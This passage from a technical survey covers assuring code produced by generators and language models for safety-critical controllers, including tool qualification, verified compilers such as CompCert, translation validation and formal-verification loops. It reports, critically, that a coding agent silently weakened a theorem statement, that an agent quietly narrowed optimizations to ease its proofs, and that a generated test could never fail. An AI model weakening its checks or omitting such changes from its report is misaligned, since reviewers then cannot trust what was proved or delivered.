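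They would gain little from it, because even if a tool always gives the same output for the same input, tests may not show how it will handle new inputs. If KCG translates a comparison correctly in a hundred drawings, it will almost certainly translate the next one correctly, because it applies the same rule. A repeatable language model may write `>=` for one wording of the tank's rule and `>` for another with the same meaning.

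Kornecki recommends analyzing a code generator under normal and abnormal conditions to find what could make it produce wrong code. The tool should also generate code only when conditions are normal. A compiler usually stops with an error message when given a malformed program, but a language model given contradictory requirements may follow one of them and produce a plausible program with no sign of the contradiction.

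Finally, the top levels require access to the tool's design. Kornecki found that vendors usually treat their translation algorithm as a trade secret, and judged that an attempt to qualify a tool will most likely fail without disclosure. Even full disclosure would not be enough for a language model, because no one can trace a requirement to particular weights. A more capable model will not remove any of these obstacles, because none of them depends on the error rate.

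### Whether a language model is just another fallible author

Many engineers would answer that programmers fail these conditions too. A programmer has no operational requirements, gives different answers on different days and makes mistakes nobody can list in advance. The standards require other people to review and test the code, and have never called for qualifying the programmer. On this view, a language model is another fallible author, and its code should go through the same process. Qt's *Axivion for AI Powered Workflows*, a page for a commercial code-analysis product, takes this position and promises that AI-generated code gets the same treatment as human-written code.

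The argument is correct that an unreliable author can contribute to a safe product. Most verification objectives concern the code and the requirements, and a test at 90 °C reveals the wrong comparison sign regardless of who or what wrote the code. The tool rules support the same conclusion without the comparison to people, because a tool needs no qualification if others verify its output.

But identical verification does not guarantee identical safety. In an invented example, a programmer leaves ten faults in a module, and reviews and tests catch 95% of them, so on average 0.5 faults remain. A language model also leaves ten faults, but half are of a kind that reviewers rarely look for, and the process catches only 50% of those. The average number left is

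$$5 \times 0.05 + 5 \times 0.5 = 2.75$$

The verified code now has more than five times as many faults, although both authors made the same number of mistakes. Whether language models differ from people in this way is an empirical question. But engineers trust reviews because of decades of experience with human mistakes, and that experience may not apply to language models.

ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 also require developers to be competent for their work. This requirement has no obvious equivalent for a language model, so replacing a human author with a model removes one safeguard, even if the reviews stay the same.

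Another difficulty is keeping the tests independent of the code, particularly if one model writes both. Seres (2025), in *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, gives the example of a routine that converts a sensor's electrical reading into a temperature. The generated test gets its expected answer by calling the same routine, so it can never fail. A human could make this mistake too, but a separate tester working from the requirement would be unlikely to repeat it.

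In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA rejects the comparison with people and tells engineers to treat AI as an algorithm or computer, because describing it as a person blurs who is responsible. The roadmap is mostly about AI aboard aircraft. Its reasoning allows people to check generated code as they would check a colleague's, but a named engineer or company has to answer for the code. For the tank, the sensible course is to classify the language model as an unqualified tool and then show that the verification can catch the model's errors.

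### What regulators and engineers said in 2025 and 2026

EASA (2026) gives the clearest statement of the same logic from a regulator, in a discussion paper for a September 2026 conference of civil aviation authorities. It says that AI-based tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. If a safety-related activity relies on an output without such verification, the tool should have a qualification that matches the risk. The paper is not a rule, and it covers AI tools of every kind, mentioning large language models only as a topic for an upcoming event.

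EASA is still developing more detailed guidance. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, lists "Trustworthy AI tools" as a separate strand of work for 2024 to 2027. EASA also took comments until August 2026 on a new issue of its AI concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation.

Standards committees are working on how far to trust AI tools. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which reproduces the international report ISO/IEC TR 5469, sorts uses of AI by their final impact on the system. The report's planned successor is the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, whose scope, as published by the British standards body BSI, includes using AI to design, develop and verify safety-related functions. According to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), workshop slides from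 a project on Linux in safety applications, the draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The slides also list ED-324/ARP6983, an aviation document on AI planned for the end of 2026.

Among practitioners, Seres says qualification under DO-330 is "currently not feasible for LLMs". He wants developers to trace every AI-generated item and record whether someone has reviewed it. His company sells software for this kind of work, but the obstacles to qualification support his assessment. LHP, an engineering consultancy, advises carmakers to treat the whole AI workflow as a tool and assign it a confidence level under ISO 26262. It would reject even a correct item if the session that produced it had no recorded prompt or model identity.

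Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, classify uses of language models by the model's autonomy, the impact of its output and how easily people can observe the result. The last two resemble the judgments in ISO 26262. Autonomy is a useful addition because a model that edits files and runs tests by itself can cause errors outside the item a reviewer sees. Thomas and Wagner warn against both rejecting these tools without good reason and relying on them too much.

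Even if the rules permit the verification route, faster development could undermine it. More than 50 partners in AI4SDV, a European research project on vehicle software, hope that AI will eventually support up to 80% of engineering tasks. In idw's *Fraunhofer IESE Brings Safety Engineering to Trustworthy AI-Assisted Development of Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026), Jan Reich, who heads safety engineering at one of the partners, warns that faster development has little point if the safety case lags months behind. Reviewers under pressure to keep up have less time for each line, and the argument for leaving the generator unqualified depends on their review.

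*An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* (Slotosch, 2025) proposes automating much of the checking too. AI tools would design the architecture, write the code and tests, and carry out reviews, while conventional static analysis and code coverage would validate the results with very little human intervention. Slotosch calls the concept primarily theoretical. For the tank, those two conventional checks would be too weak to earn a TD1 rating. If the model wrote 93 instead of 90 in both the code and the tests, static analysis would not flag the number, and the tests would run every line and pass.

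## Proving a translator correct or checking each translation

Engineers who verify generated code by hand have to repeat the work every time the generator runs. They can avoid most of this work if the generator's input has an exact mathematical meaning, as a C program or a SCADE diagram does. They can either prove once that the generator always preserves the meaning of its input, or write a program that checks each output against its input. The certifier can then rely on the proof or the checker instead of the generator's development history.

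### What the translation has to preserve

Both options need a definition of "keeps the meaning". Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, bases the definition on a program's observable behavior, which is the sequence of its inputs and outputs together with how the run ends. The program may finish, run forever or "go wrong", which means it attempts something the language leaves undefined, such as division by zero. For the tank, the sequence consists of sensor readings and heater commands.

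Let $S \Downarrow B$ mean that the source program $S$ can produce behavior $B$, and likewise for the compiled program $C$. The strictest definition would require both programs to have exactly the same behaviors:

$$\forall B,\quad S \Downarrow B \iff C \Downarrow B$$

Ordinary compilers harmlessly violate the requirement that a compiled program behave exactly like its source. C lets a compiler choose the order in which a program evaluates the parts of an expression, so the compiled program may have fewer behaviors than the source. An optimizer may also delete a division whose result the program never uses, so the compiled program no longer goes wrong at that point when the divisor is zero.

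A more useful definition of semantic preservation applies only to source programs that never go wrong, and allows the compiled program no new behaviors:

$$\text{if } S \text{ never goes wrong, then}\quad \forall B,\quad C \Downarrow B \Rightarrow S \Downarrow B$$

This is enough to ensure that a safety property proved for the source also holds for the machine code. Suppose engineers have proved that every behavior of the tank's C program turns the heater off at a reading of 90 °C or more. Every behavior of the compiled program is also a behavior of the C program, so the compiled program turns the heater off at those readings too.

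A compiler could also preserve only the program's compliance with its specification. Leroy's example is a program that must print a prime number. If the source prints 7 and the compiled program prints 11, the program still meets its specification, although its behavior has changed. This gives an optimizer more freedom, but changing the specification may then require redoing the compiler's correctness proof.

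The guarantee applies only if the source never goes wrong, so it does not hold if the tank's program divides by a sensor value that can be zero, however good the compiler is. Engineers have to rule out such errors separately, with static analysis or a proof about the source.

### How a simulation proof works

A controller can run in infinitely many ways, so nobody can compare the source program and the compiled program run by run. In a simulation proof, the prover instead defines when a state of one program matches a state of the other, then shows that every step keeps the states matched.

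For the tank, the state of the source program is the line it is about to execute and the values of its variables. The state of the compiled program is the next instruction and the contents of the registers and memory. Suppose the compiler keeps the variable `reading` in register 5. Two states then match if the next instruction belongs to the current source line and register 5 holds the value of `reading`. The prover has to establish that:

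- the two programs start in matching states;
- whenever the states match and the source takes a step, the compiled program can take steps with the same inputs and outputs and arrive at a matching state;
- if the source has finished in one of two matching states, the compiled program has finished too, with the same result.

One cycle with a reading of 91 °C could look like this:

| Step in the source | Instructions in the compiled program | Input or output | Why the states still match |
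|---|---|---|---|
| Read the sensor into `reading` | Call the sensor routine, copy the result to register 5 | Sensor returns 91 | `reading` and register 5 both hold 91 |
| Test `reading >= 90` | Compare register 5 with 90, then branch | None | Both programs take the "off" branch |
| Command the heater off | Load the value for "off", call the heater routine | Heater off | Both programs are at the end of the cycle |

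The proof treats the reading as an unknown, so it covers every possible value. If the compiler had produced a "greater than" comparison, the proof of the second row would fail, because at exactly 90 °C the source would take the "off" branch and the machine code would not. Testing would reveal this error only if the tester thought to try 90 °C.

Optimizations complicate the second requirement. If a compiler deletes an instruction that does nothing, the source program takes a step while the compiled program takes none. A proof that allowed this without limit would also accept a compiled program that hangs forever while the source keeps taking silent steps, a problem called infinite stuttering. To prevent this, the proof assigns a measure, such as a natural number, to each source state and requires it to decrease whenever the compiled program takes no step. A natural number can't decrease forever,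 so the compiled program must eventually take a step. Infinite stuttering matters for control software because its main loop is supposed to run forever.

The argument so far shows that the compiled program can do whatever the source does. The definition requires the reverse, that the compiled program does nothing else. This follows if the compiled program is deterministic, meaning that it has only one possible behavior for given responses from the outside world, because the simulation has already shown that the source can behave the same way. Leroy proves determinism separately for the assembly language, which is easy because each instruction has one result.

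Real compilers work in many passes, each with its own intermediate language. If every pass preserves the program's meaning, the whole chain does, so people can write the proof one pass at a time.

### CompCert's theorem and what it leaves to trust

CompCert is the best-known compiler with such a proof. It translates a large subset of C, and its first version produced code for the PowerPC, a processor popular in avionics. Leroy wrote most of it directly in the language of Coq, a proof assistant that checks proofs mechanically and now goes by the name Rocq. The theorem is:

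$$\forall S, C, B \notin \mathrm{Wrong},\quad \mathrm{Comp}(S) = \mathrm{OK}(C) \,\wedge\, S \Downarrow B \;\Rightarrow\; C \Downarrow B$$

If the compiler produces $C$ from a source program, then $C$ can reproduce any behavior of the source that does not go wrong. If the source cannot go wrong, determinism also ensures that $C$ does only what the source can do. The compiler may instead stop with an error. The theorem does not limit how often this happens, so Leroy relies on ordinary testing for that, whereas Axon has a totality theorem.

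The proof for the back end, which covers the passes from a simple intermediate language to assembly code, took about two person-years. The development is about 37,000 lines of Coq, of which only 14% is the compiler itself. A separate proof covers the front end. Checking everything took 7.5 minutes of processor time on a 2009 computer, so a certifier can repeat the check instead of relying on the developers' report.

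Makers of critical software often turn off compiler optimizations because they don't trust them. CompCert's optimizations are proved correct, so using them can recover some of the lost speed. In an encryption test, the program compiled with CompCert took 39% as long to run as the one compiled with the widely used GCC compiler without optimization. With GCC's first optimization level, the program took 29% as long.

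The trusted base is much smaller than for an ordinary compiler, but it still has several parts:

| Part of the trusted base (2009 version) | What an error there could do |
|---|---|
| Definitions of the C subset and the processor | The theorem could hold for a language or processor that differs from the real one |
| Coq and the three logical axioms the proof uses | Coq could accept an invalid proof |
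| Conversion of the Coq program into an executable compiler | The compiler that runs could differ from the one in the proof |
| Parser that reads the C text | The compiler could faithfully translate a misread program |
| Routine that writes out the assembly text | A correct instruction could come out as a wrong one |
| Assembler and linker | The final file could differ from the assembly text |

The routine that writes the assembly text also expands some operations, such as conversions between integers and floating-point numbers, into fixed sequences of instructions. CompCert's models of memory and floating-point arithmetic were too abstract to prove these sequences correct. Leroy argues that they can be trusted because GCC and other compilers use the same ones, so programmers have tested them extensively. That argument is reasonable, but it relies on testing, which the proof was meant to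 replace.

### Checking each translation

In translation validation, the compiler doesn't have to be proved correct. After each run, a second program called a validator compares the source with the compiled code and returns "true" only if it can establish that they have the same meaning. No program can decide this for every possible pair, so a sound validator will reject some correct translations, which is inconvenient but not dangerous.

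The validator may itself contain errors. A verified validator comes with a proof that its approval is reliable, where $S \approx C$ means that $C$ preserves the meaning of $S$:

$$\forall S, C,\quad \mathrm{Validate}(S, C) = \mathrm{true} \;\Rightarrow\; S \approx C$$

An engineer can then wrap any compiler in a short procedure that runs the compiler, passes on any error, runs the validator on the result, and returns the compiled code only if the validator accepts it. Leroy shows that this combination meets the definition of a verified compiler. If the procedure returns $C$, the validator must have accepted $C$, so $C$ preserves the meaning of $S$ by the proof about the validator.

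This argument does not depend on how the compiler works. The compiler could be full of errors, or its source code could be secret. It could even be a language model, as long as its input and output both have an exact meaning. The approach is worthwhile if the validator is smaller and simpler than the compiler. If a pass has the same input and output language, as most optimizations do, the procedure can also return the original program after a rejection, losing only speed.

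CompCert combines the two methods. When it assigns variables to processor registers, it uses an unproved heuristic and then checks the result with proved code. In Leroy's experience, validation works best for advanced optimizations and has little benefit for simple passes.

In credible compilation, the compiler makes validation easier by supplying, along with its output, a certificate that describes what it did. Suppose an optimizer deletes an assignment whose value the tank's program never uses. The certificate could state, for each point in the program, which variables have the same value in the old and new versions. The validator only has to confirm these statements, not discover them. It rejects a wrong certificate, so the part of the compiler that writes certificates doesn't have to be proved correct either.

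Proof-carrying code is for users who may never see the source. The producer ships the compiled code with a proof that it has a stated property, usually that it never reads or writes memory it shouldn't. The user checks the proof, so they don't have to trust the producer or the compiler. Java uses a simple form of this when it checks the types in compiled code before running it. Memory safety would not be enough for the tank, because a memory-safe program could still never turn the heater off. For a richer property, the compiler needs a proof about the source program, which it converts into a proof about the compiled code.

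### Framatome's toolchain for reactor protection

Berard and Kreckel (2026), in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*, describe a product that uses both methods in sequence. TELEPERM XS is Framatome's family of digital safety systems for nuclear plants, including the systems that shut down a reactor. Control engineers draw a diagram from more than 100 types of qualified function blocks, such as adders and switches, and connect the blocks with signal lines. From then on the tools run automatically, and nobody is allowed to intervene:

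1. A code generator turns the diagram into C, which consists mostly of calls to the precompiled blocks and code that moves signals between them.
2. An independent verifier compares the C code with the diagram.
3. If the comparison succeeds, CompCert compiles the C code for an ARM processor.
4. A conventional linker combines the results.

The verifier is a translation validator. It reads the C code and lists every block with its type and parameters, every input and output module and network message, and every connection with its source, destination and any negation. This list must match the diagram exactly, so the comparison would fail if a block were missing, a wire swapped or a message added.

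The right blocks with the right connections can still give a wrong result if the program calls them in the wrong order. If a signal runs from one block to another, the program must call the first before the second in each cycle. In the paper's example, a standard controller with 17 blocks, ADD1 and CO1 must both run before MUL1, and MUL1 must run before SWITCH1. ADD1 and CO1 can run in either order.

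| Calling order | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ADD1, CO1, MUL1, SWITCH1 | Passes | Every block runs after the blocks it depends on |
| CO1, ADD1, MUL1, SWITCH1 | Passes | ADD1 and CO1 may run in either order |
| ADD1, MUL1, CO1, SWITCH1 | Fails | MUL1 runs before CO1 has produced its value |
| ADD1, CO1, SWITCH1, MUL1 | Fails | SWITCH1 runs before MUL1 has produced its value |

Of the 24 possible orders of these four blocks, only the first two in the table pass. A wrong order would be easy to miss in testing. A block that runs too early would probably use the input value from the previous cycle, which is almost the same as the new one if the signal changes slowly.

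In the same diagram, ADD3, SWITCH2 and DELAY1 form a feedback loop, so each would have to run before the others. The verifier breaks the loop by splitting the delay block into two parts, the second of which depends on the first only in the next cycle. The remaining constraints are consistent.

The diagram doesn't prescribe an order for the code to follow, so Framatome's verifier derives its ordering constraints from the signal lines alone. Two earlier tools, RETRANS for the same platform and GET-R1 for a Russian one, rely on ordering hints stored with the specification. The code generator often writes those hints itself, so a check against them depends partly on the program under test.

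For the same reason, Framatome requires that the generator and the verifier share no source code. If both used the same routine to load the saved diagram, and that routine dropped the mark that negates a signal, the generator would leave out the negation, the verifier would check the code against a diagram without it, and the wrong code would pass. Separate programs prevent this kind of shared error, but they don't prevent misunderstandings shared by the two teams. Knight and Leveson found coincident failures among 27 separately written versions of a program, which is a reason not to assume that separate programs fail independently.

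Berard and Kreckel argue that the comparison is enough to establish semantic preservation, but they report no machine-checked proof of the verifier program. By the definitions above, the verifier is an unverified validator, so it belongs to the trusted base. Trusting it is easier to accept because its task is simple, since the generated code is straight-line and consists mostly of calls.

The CompCert stage also has a gap, because the theorem does not cover the code that expands copies of C structures. The generated code stores each signal in a small structure and spends much of its time copying these structures, so the gap affects one of the program's most frequent operations. The copies were also slow, because CompCert's optimizations do not apply to them.

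Berard and Kreckel fixed both problems in a research version called Chamois-CompCert, which uses translation validation inside a verified compiler. An unproved routine proposes ways to merge neighboring copies, and a proved checker accepts or rejects each proposal. A fully proved pass then splits each copy into pieces that the processor can move directly, leaving a simple one-to-one translation as the only unproved step for copies. On 82 processors running a real safety system specification, the routines that bring in input signals became 1.64 times faster on average, and 1.90 times faster after the code generator also put the signals in a convenient order. These improvements are not yet in the product.

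The assembler and linker are still in the trusted base. In an earlier nuclear project, engineers checked their output with a tool called Valex, which compared the finished executable with CompCert's internal assembly code. Berard and Kreckel also cite some independent evidence for the compiler as a whole. Researchers fed compilers large numbers of random C programs and found that CompCert's bug rate was orders of magnitude lower than that of ordinary compilers.

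Even with all this, Berard and Kreckel don't expect the toolchain to replace any tests of the finished system. They see its main benefit as letting engineers rely on checks of the diagram, where they usually run simulations and model checking (an automated search for violations of a property). Those results apply to the reactor only if the executable code does what the diagram describes.

Vélus, a compiler that has been proved correct, could shorten the chain. It translates Lustre, the language SCADE descends from, directly into CompCert's internal form of C, so there would be no C text to generate and verify. But it doesn't yet have the graphical tools that the nuclear industry needs.

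### The cost when a coding agent does the work

For human developers, proving an optimization correct usually takes longer than checking its results, but nobody had measured the difference. In *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development*, Rinard (2026) had the coding agent Claude Code do both. Claude Code added three optimizations to Axon, a compiler it had written earlier, building each one first with certificates for checking each translation and then with a full correctness proof. The optimizations remove unreachable code, remove dead assignments (those whose values the program never reads), and replace variables with constants where possible.

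Active time is the time the agent spent working or interacting with its supervisor. Tokens are the units of text that it generated.

| Optimization | Method | Active time (h:min) | Tokens (millions) | Lines of proof added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachable code | Certificate | 0:18 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Unreachable code | Proof | 5:58 | 12.27 | 4,348 |
| Unreachable code and dead assignments | Certificate | 1:05 | 1.86 | 0 |
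| Unreachable code and dead assignments | Proof | 8:11 | 16.35 | 8,158 |
| Constants | Certificate | 1:10 | 1.75 | 0 |
| Constants | Proof | 9:40 | 17.86 | 6,131 |
| Updates to the certificate checker | Shared by all three | 3:55 | 7.04 | 791 |

The proofs took 19.9, 7.6 and 8.3 times as much active time as the certificates. These ratios leave out the last row. The certificate checker at first rejected some correct certificates, for example when an instruction jumped to itself. It also needed better reasoning about expressions and more speed. Most of these updates required new proof work because the checker has its own correctness proof. Counting the updates toward the certificate method lowers the ratios to between 3.5 and 4.3, and raises the certificate time for unreachable code from 18 minutes to 99.

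Rinard regards the checker as infrastructure that every optimization can use, which would make the higher ratios the relevant ones. That is fair for a team that plans many optimizations. The lower ratios are more accurate for a team that needs only two or three, and even they exclude the work of building the original checker, which Axon already had.

When proofs became difficult, the agent repeatedly limited what the optimization did. Its first verified version of unreachable-code elimination replaced the instructions with "halt" instead of removing them, because removal would have changed jump targets and complicated the proof. Its first version of dead-assignment elimination handled only three of nine kinds of assignment, and the supervisor had to ask for the rest. Unlike the weakened theorems in Axon's original development, these shortcuts did not make the compiler unsafe, since each proof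 still covered what the code did. But a reviewer who checks only that the proof succeeded would not notice that part of the optimization was missing.

The agent also chose slower algorithms because they were easier to prove correct. On the largest test program, the verified optimization for constants took almost ten times as long as the certificate version, even counting the time to check the certificate. On small programs, the certificate version was often slower because checking took up most of its time. Compile time matters little for a controller that a team compiles once per release, but it affects how often engineers can rebuild during development.

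The comparison involved one agent, one supervisor, one compiler and three fairly simple optimizations. Rinard expects the gap to be larger for complex optimizations such as register allocation. He suggests using certificates while an optimization is still changing and proving the optimization correct after its design has settled, because every change to a verified optimization means repairing its proof.

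An agent can also produce proofs of a size that used to take experts months. Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, used Claude Code on CertiCoq, a compiler for the language Rocq users write programs in. One of its passes gives every intermediate result a name, so that `f(g(x))` becomes "let `a` be `g(x)`, then compute `f(a)`". The agent's proof that this pass preserves meaning is about 7,800 lines long and took about 96 hours, with 114 prompts from the supervisor. The only manual edits to the proofs were to two commands near the end of one file.

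Human experts had spent several months on a 5,300-line proof for a closely related pass, but the two efforts are not directly comparable because the experts had to invent the proof technique, while the agent had their finished proof as a template. Before it was told to follow the template, the agent stalled with the proof half finished. Still, Paraskevopoulou reports that one author had earlier tried to write this proof by hand and put it aside as too complex, so the template did not make the task trivial.

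The theorem covers only programs that terminate. The usual technique for programs that run forever requires the compiled program to take at least as many steps as the source, and this pass can shorten a program from three steps to two. The agent produced that counterexample, but it also silently removed the step requirement from the statement. Paraskevopoulou caught the change only when the top-level theorem needed the missing part. This limit would be a serious gap for a control program, because the theorem would cover the calculation within one cycle but not the endless loop that repeats it.

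### Errors that a faithful translation keeps

If an engineer types 93 instead of 90 into the tank's diagram, a toolchain like Framatome's will carry the 93 through every stage to the processor. Other errors are harder to see because the program's text looks right.

Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC-Arduino*, study one such error in low-cost industrial controllers. In their example, a tank's level sensor delivers a number from 0 to 1,023. The program multiplies it by 100, divides by 1,023 to get a percentage, and sounds an alarm at 80% or more. On an Arduino Uno, an ordinary integer has 16 bits and can't exceed 32,767. At a reading of 898, which means that the tank is about 88% full, the multiplication gives 89,800. The processor keeps only the lowest 16 bits:

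$$89{,}800 - 65{,}536 = 24{,}264, \qquad \frac{24{,}264}{1{,}023} \approx 23.7$$

The program computes a level of 23%, and the alarm does not sound while the tank keeps filling. The same program works on a 32-bit board. A verified compiler would not prevent this error, because the overflow comes from the program's own arithmetic at the board's word size, and a correct translation has to reproduce it. The engineer can fix the program by using a wider integer for the intermediate result.

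To find such errors, engineers have to verify the program with the processor's actual word size and state which inputs are possible. When Dantas and colleagues checked 123 real programs at 16 bits without limits on the inputs, their tool reported overflows in 54 of them. All 54 were false alarms that required impossible sensor values, such as −32,764. Limiting each input to the range its hardware can deliver removed all the false alarms.

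That result has limits. The tool proved 32 of the 123 programs free of overflow and could not decide the other 91. It found no genuine defect of this kind in any of them, probably because most of the programs consist of on-off logic and timers. An overflow requires an operation such as multiplying a sensor value that ranges from 0 to 1,023 by 33 or more. Dantas and colleagues also worked only with models and have not yet confirmed the failure on a physical board. The error is rare, but a certifier can check for it easily. It tends to occur where a program converts a sensor reading into physical units, which is also where many safety limits apply.

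Semantic preservation also leaves out time. The record of observable behavior lists readings and commands in order, but not when they happened. A compiler could satisfy CompCert's theorem and still produce code so slow that the tank's cycle takes 1.5 seconds instead of 0.5. The proof would cover the comparison with 90 °C but not the 1.25-second limit on the cycle, so engineers have to establish the timing on the actual processor. Leroy's proof also assumes that memory never runs out, and on a small controller someone has to show separately that it won't.

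## Verifying controller code written by a language model

A verified compiler guarantees that the compiled program behaves only as its source allows. If a language model writes the tank's controller from the sentence "turn the heater off before the tank gets too hot", no proof or validator can show that the code preserves the sentence's meaning, because the sentence does not define an exact set of behaviors. Engineers have to check the code against separate, precise requirements. An assessor then needs to know who wrote those requirements and whether the check compares the code with them.

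### FORGE's loop of generation and verification

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built FORGE, a set of tools that treats a language model's code as a first draft and uses formal verification to improve it. The model writes Java, because its training data contains far more Java than any language designed for proofs. The tools derive formal models from the Java automatically, and the developer never has to read them. One round works like this:

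1. Engineers supply numbered requirements and a description of the system.
2. The language model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the Java in stages, from the overall structure down to the control logic. It also records which requirement each part of the code implements. A developer reviews each stage.
3. Quick checks establish that the code compiles, that every requirement has some code linked to it, and that the code follows FORGE's coding rules.
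4. Scripts extract a state machine from the Java, which consists of the controller's modes, the transitions between them and the condition for each transition.
5. Further scripts turn the extracted models into input for three verifiers.
6. The tools translate each failure into a correction that names the lines of Java at fault and suggests a change. The model receives the corrections and starts the next round.

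The extraction works only because the coding rules are strict. The controller must be a single method with two levels of if-else, the outer for the current mode and the inner for the transitions in order of priority. Every condition must have a name, and the rules forbid many compact Java constructs. These restrictions remove one difficulty with language-model code, which can otherwise have any structure.

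The three verifiers check different properties. Dafny checks each transition against a contract that states what must hold before and after the transition. FDR4 searches the whole state machine for deadlocks, in which the controller refuses every event, and for endless internal activity. Isabelle, a proof assistant, proves that every state has at least one available operation and that stated properties of the data always hold.

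Wei and colleagues tried FORGE on three published robot controllers. They first had the model write each controller ten times, using a single pass each time, then ran the full loop five times per controller. Finally, they repeated the loop but withheld the verifiers' results from the model, so the loop stopped as soon as the code compiled and the extraction succeeded.

| Controller | Modes | Requirements | Lines of Java | Verified in a single pass | Verified with the full loop | Verified without verifier feedback |
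|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRanger, a ground robot that turns away from obstacles | 3 | 23 | 221 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Last Response Engine, a safety controller for an underwater vehicle | 4 | 51 | 613 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Chemical Detector, a robot that searches for the source of a gas leak | 13 | 81 | 618 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Twelve of the 15 full runs needed two rounds, and the other three runs needed three rounds. No correction made the code fail a check it had already passed. The tools took about 1.5 to 15 minutes per run, not counting the time the model spent writing.

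The result of 0 of 30 for single passes probably understates the quality of the first drafts. Eleven of the 30 programs failed to compile, including all ten for the Chemical Detector. All ten SRanger programs contained a name that clashed with a reserved word, which is a problem with notation rather than the robot's behavior. The single passes may also have started at a disadvantage, because four of the five first drafts of the Chemical Detector in the experiment without verifier feedback passed every compilation and extraction check. That experiment is better evidence for the loop because it changed only what the model was told.

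### What the verifiers miss

Each verifier misses most of the defects that the others catch:

| Defect | Dafny | FDR4 | Isabelle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A transition violates its contract | Catches | Misses | Misses |
| A mode accepts no event, so the controller stops responding | Misses | Catches | Misses |
| The controller cycles through internal steps forever | Misses | Catches | Misses |
| A state has no operation that covers it | Misses | Misses | Catches |
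| An update breaks a stated property of the data | Misses | Misses | Catches |
| There is nothing to prove | Misses | Misses | Misses |

The Chemical Detector has a final mode for when the robot's work is over, and the model at first left that mode empty. Dafny accepted this because the mode had no transition and therefore no contract, and FDR4 accepted it too. Isabelle could not complete its proof because no operation covered the final state. Adding an idle step that leaves the robot in the same mode corrected this. Wei and colleagues describe the original behavior as benign, so a failed verification does not always mean that the robot was dangerous.

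When the model received no verifier feedback, Dafny alone rejected the final program in six of the 15 runs and Isabelle alone rejected it in two, while FDR4 never did so alone. The experiment therefore shows that a team using FORGE needs Dafny and Isabelle, but gives less reason to keep FDR4.

The last row of the table describes a vacuous proof, and FORGE produced some of these. Its scripts originally gave Dafny and Isabelle conditions that were just the word "true", so the first draft would have passed immediately. Wei and colleagues rewrote the scripts to produce real conditions and added an audit that rejects trivial ones. The audit found no trivial conditions in the reported runs, but it would miss a condition that is weak without being literally "true".

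A more serious gap for a certifier is that a script generates the contracts from the Java code, not from the requirements. Suppose the model had written 93 instead of 90 in the tank's controller. The script would turn `reading >= 93` into a contract requiring the heater to be off at 93 °C or more, which the code satisfies. The controller would not deadlock, and the code would still be linked to the right requirement. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this link check finds missing implementations but not incorrect ones.

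The contracts can still reveal mistakes. A contract may require the vehicle to enter collision-avoidance mode when an obstacle is within a certain distance, and Dafny will reject the code if a higher-priority branch can send the vehicle into a different mode. But passing FORGE's checks mostly means that the controller is self-consistent and can't get stuck. For the tank, someone who has not seen the code would have to add properties taken from the requirements, such as "the heater is off when the reading is 91 °C".

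The evaluation was also small. All three controllers suit the modeling tools FORGE's extraction was designed for, and only Claude models wrote the code. FORGE can't handle systems that combine software modes with continuous physics, so it could check the tank's 90 °C rule but not the 95 °C limit on the actual temperature. Nobody has shown that the extracted models are equivalent to the Java code. The verification results also depend on the correctness of the script that extracts the state machine, which is about 4,400 lines long and which nobody has qualified for a safety standard. Wei and colleagues therefore claim only to produce "evidence a human assurance engineer can review and trace".

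### Writing code in a language built for proof

Alternatively, the language model can write in a language whose verifier checks the program directly, so there is no need to extract a formal model from the code. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms, compares three such systems: Dafny, Lean, and Verus, which verifies Rust programs. In each, the language model has to produce an implementation, a specification and a proof. Dafny and Verus search for most of the proof automatically but often need hints, while Lean requires the author to supply the proof steps.

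Language models have become good at supplying hints. In DafnyBench, a model receives a finished program and its specification with the hints removed, and must restore them. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the best score in the original study was about 68%. In a later test of newer models, the best model solved about 89% of the tasks, and about 96% were solved by at least one model.

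Scores are much lower when the model has to start from a description in ordinary language. VeriContest, a benchmark of programming problems in Rust, counts a solution only if the specification, the code and the proof all pass. On 687 of its problems, with one attempt each, the published scores are 5.51% for GPT-5.5 and 1.88% for Claude Opus 4.7. Vempaty and colleagues reached 7.79% with a pipeline of seven agents built on Opus 4.7, but they warn that the systems were not allowed equal attempts and repairs.

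Much of that difficulty lies in the specification. The pipeline produced 1,316 programs that were proved correct and passed their tests, but only 535 (41%) had specifications that passed the benchmark's checks. One check tests whether the specification accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. In a safety project, engineers should write the specification themselves and leave the model the part it is better at.

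The published figure for Lean is even lower. Wei and colleagues cite the CLEVER benchmark, on which models completely solved about one of 161 problems. That result is a poor guide to what a supervised agent can now do, since Claude Code wrote the whole Axon compiler and its proofs in Lean. CLEVER's models also had to write the specifications, and they had no supervisor to catch their mistakes.

A verified program can still be too slow. *AxDafny* (2026) describes an agent that produced verified Dafny programs for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty competition problems. After translation to Python, only six of the 52 passed the competition's own tests. None failed for a wrong answer, but 44 exceeded the time limit and two ran out of memory. A controller would normally use a faster language than Python, but the tank's 1.25-second cycle limit would still need a separate check.

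### Code for industrial controllers

Many factories run their machines with programmable logic controllers (PLCs). A PLC repeats a scan in which it reads its inputs, runs its program and updates its outputs. The IEC 61131-3 standard defines the languages for these programs, including Structured Text, which resembles Pascal.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, built a benchmark of 301 Structured Text tasks, each with a hidden reference program. They ran each generated program and its reference on the same inputs and compared every output after every scan. Across eight language models and four ways of using them, 84% of the generated programs compiled but only 72% matched their references.

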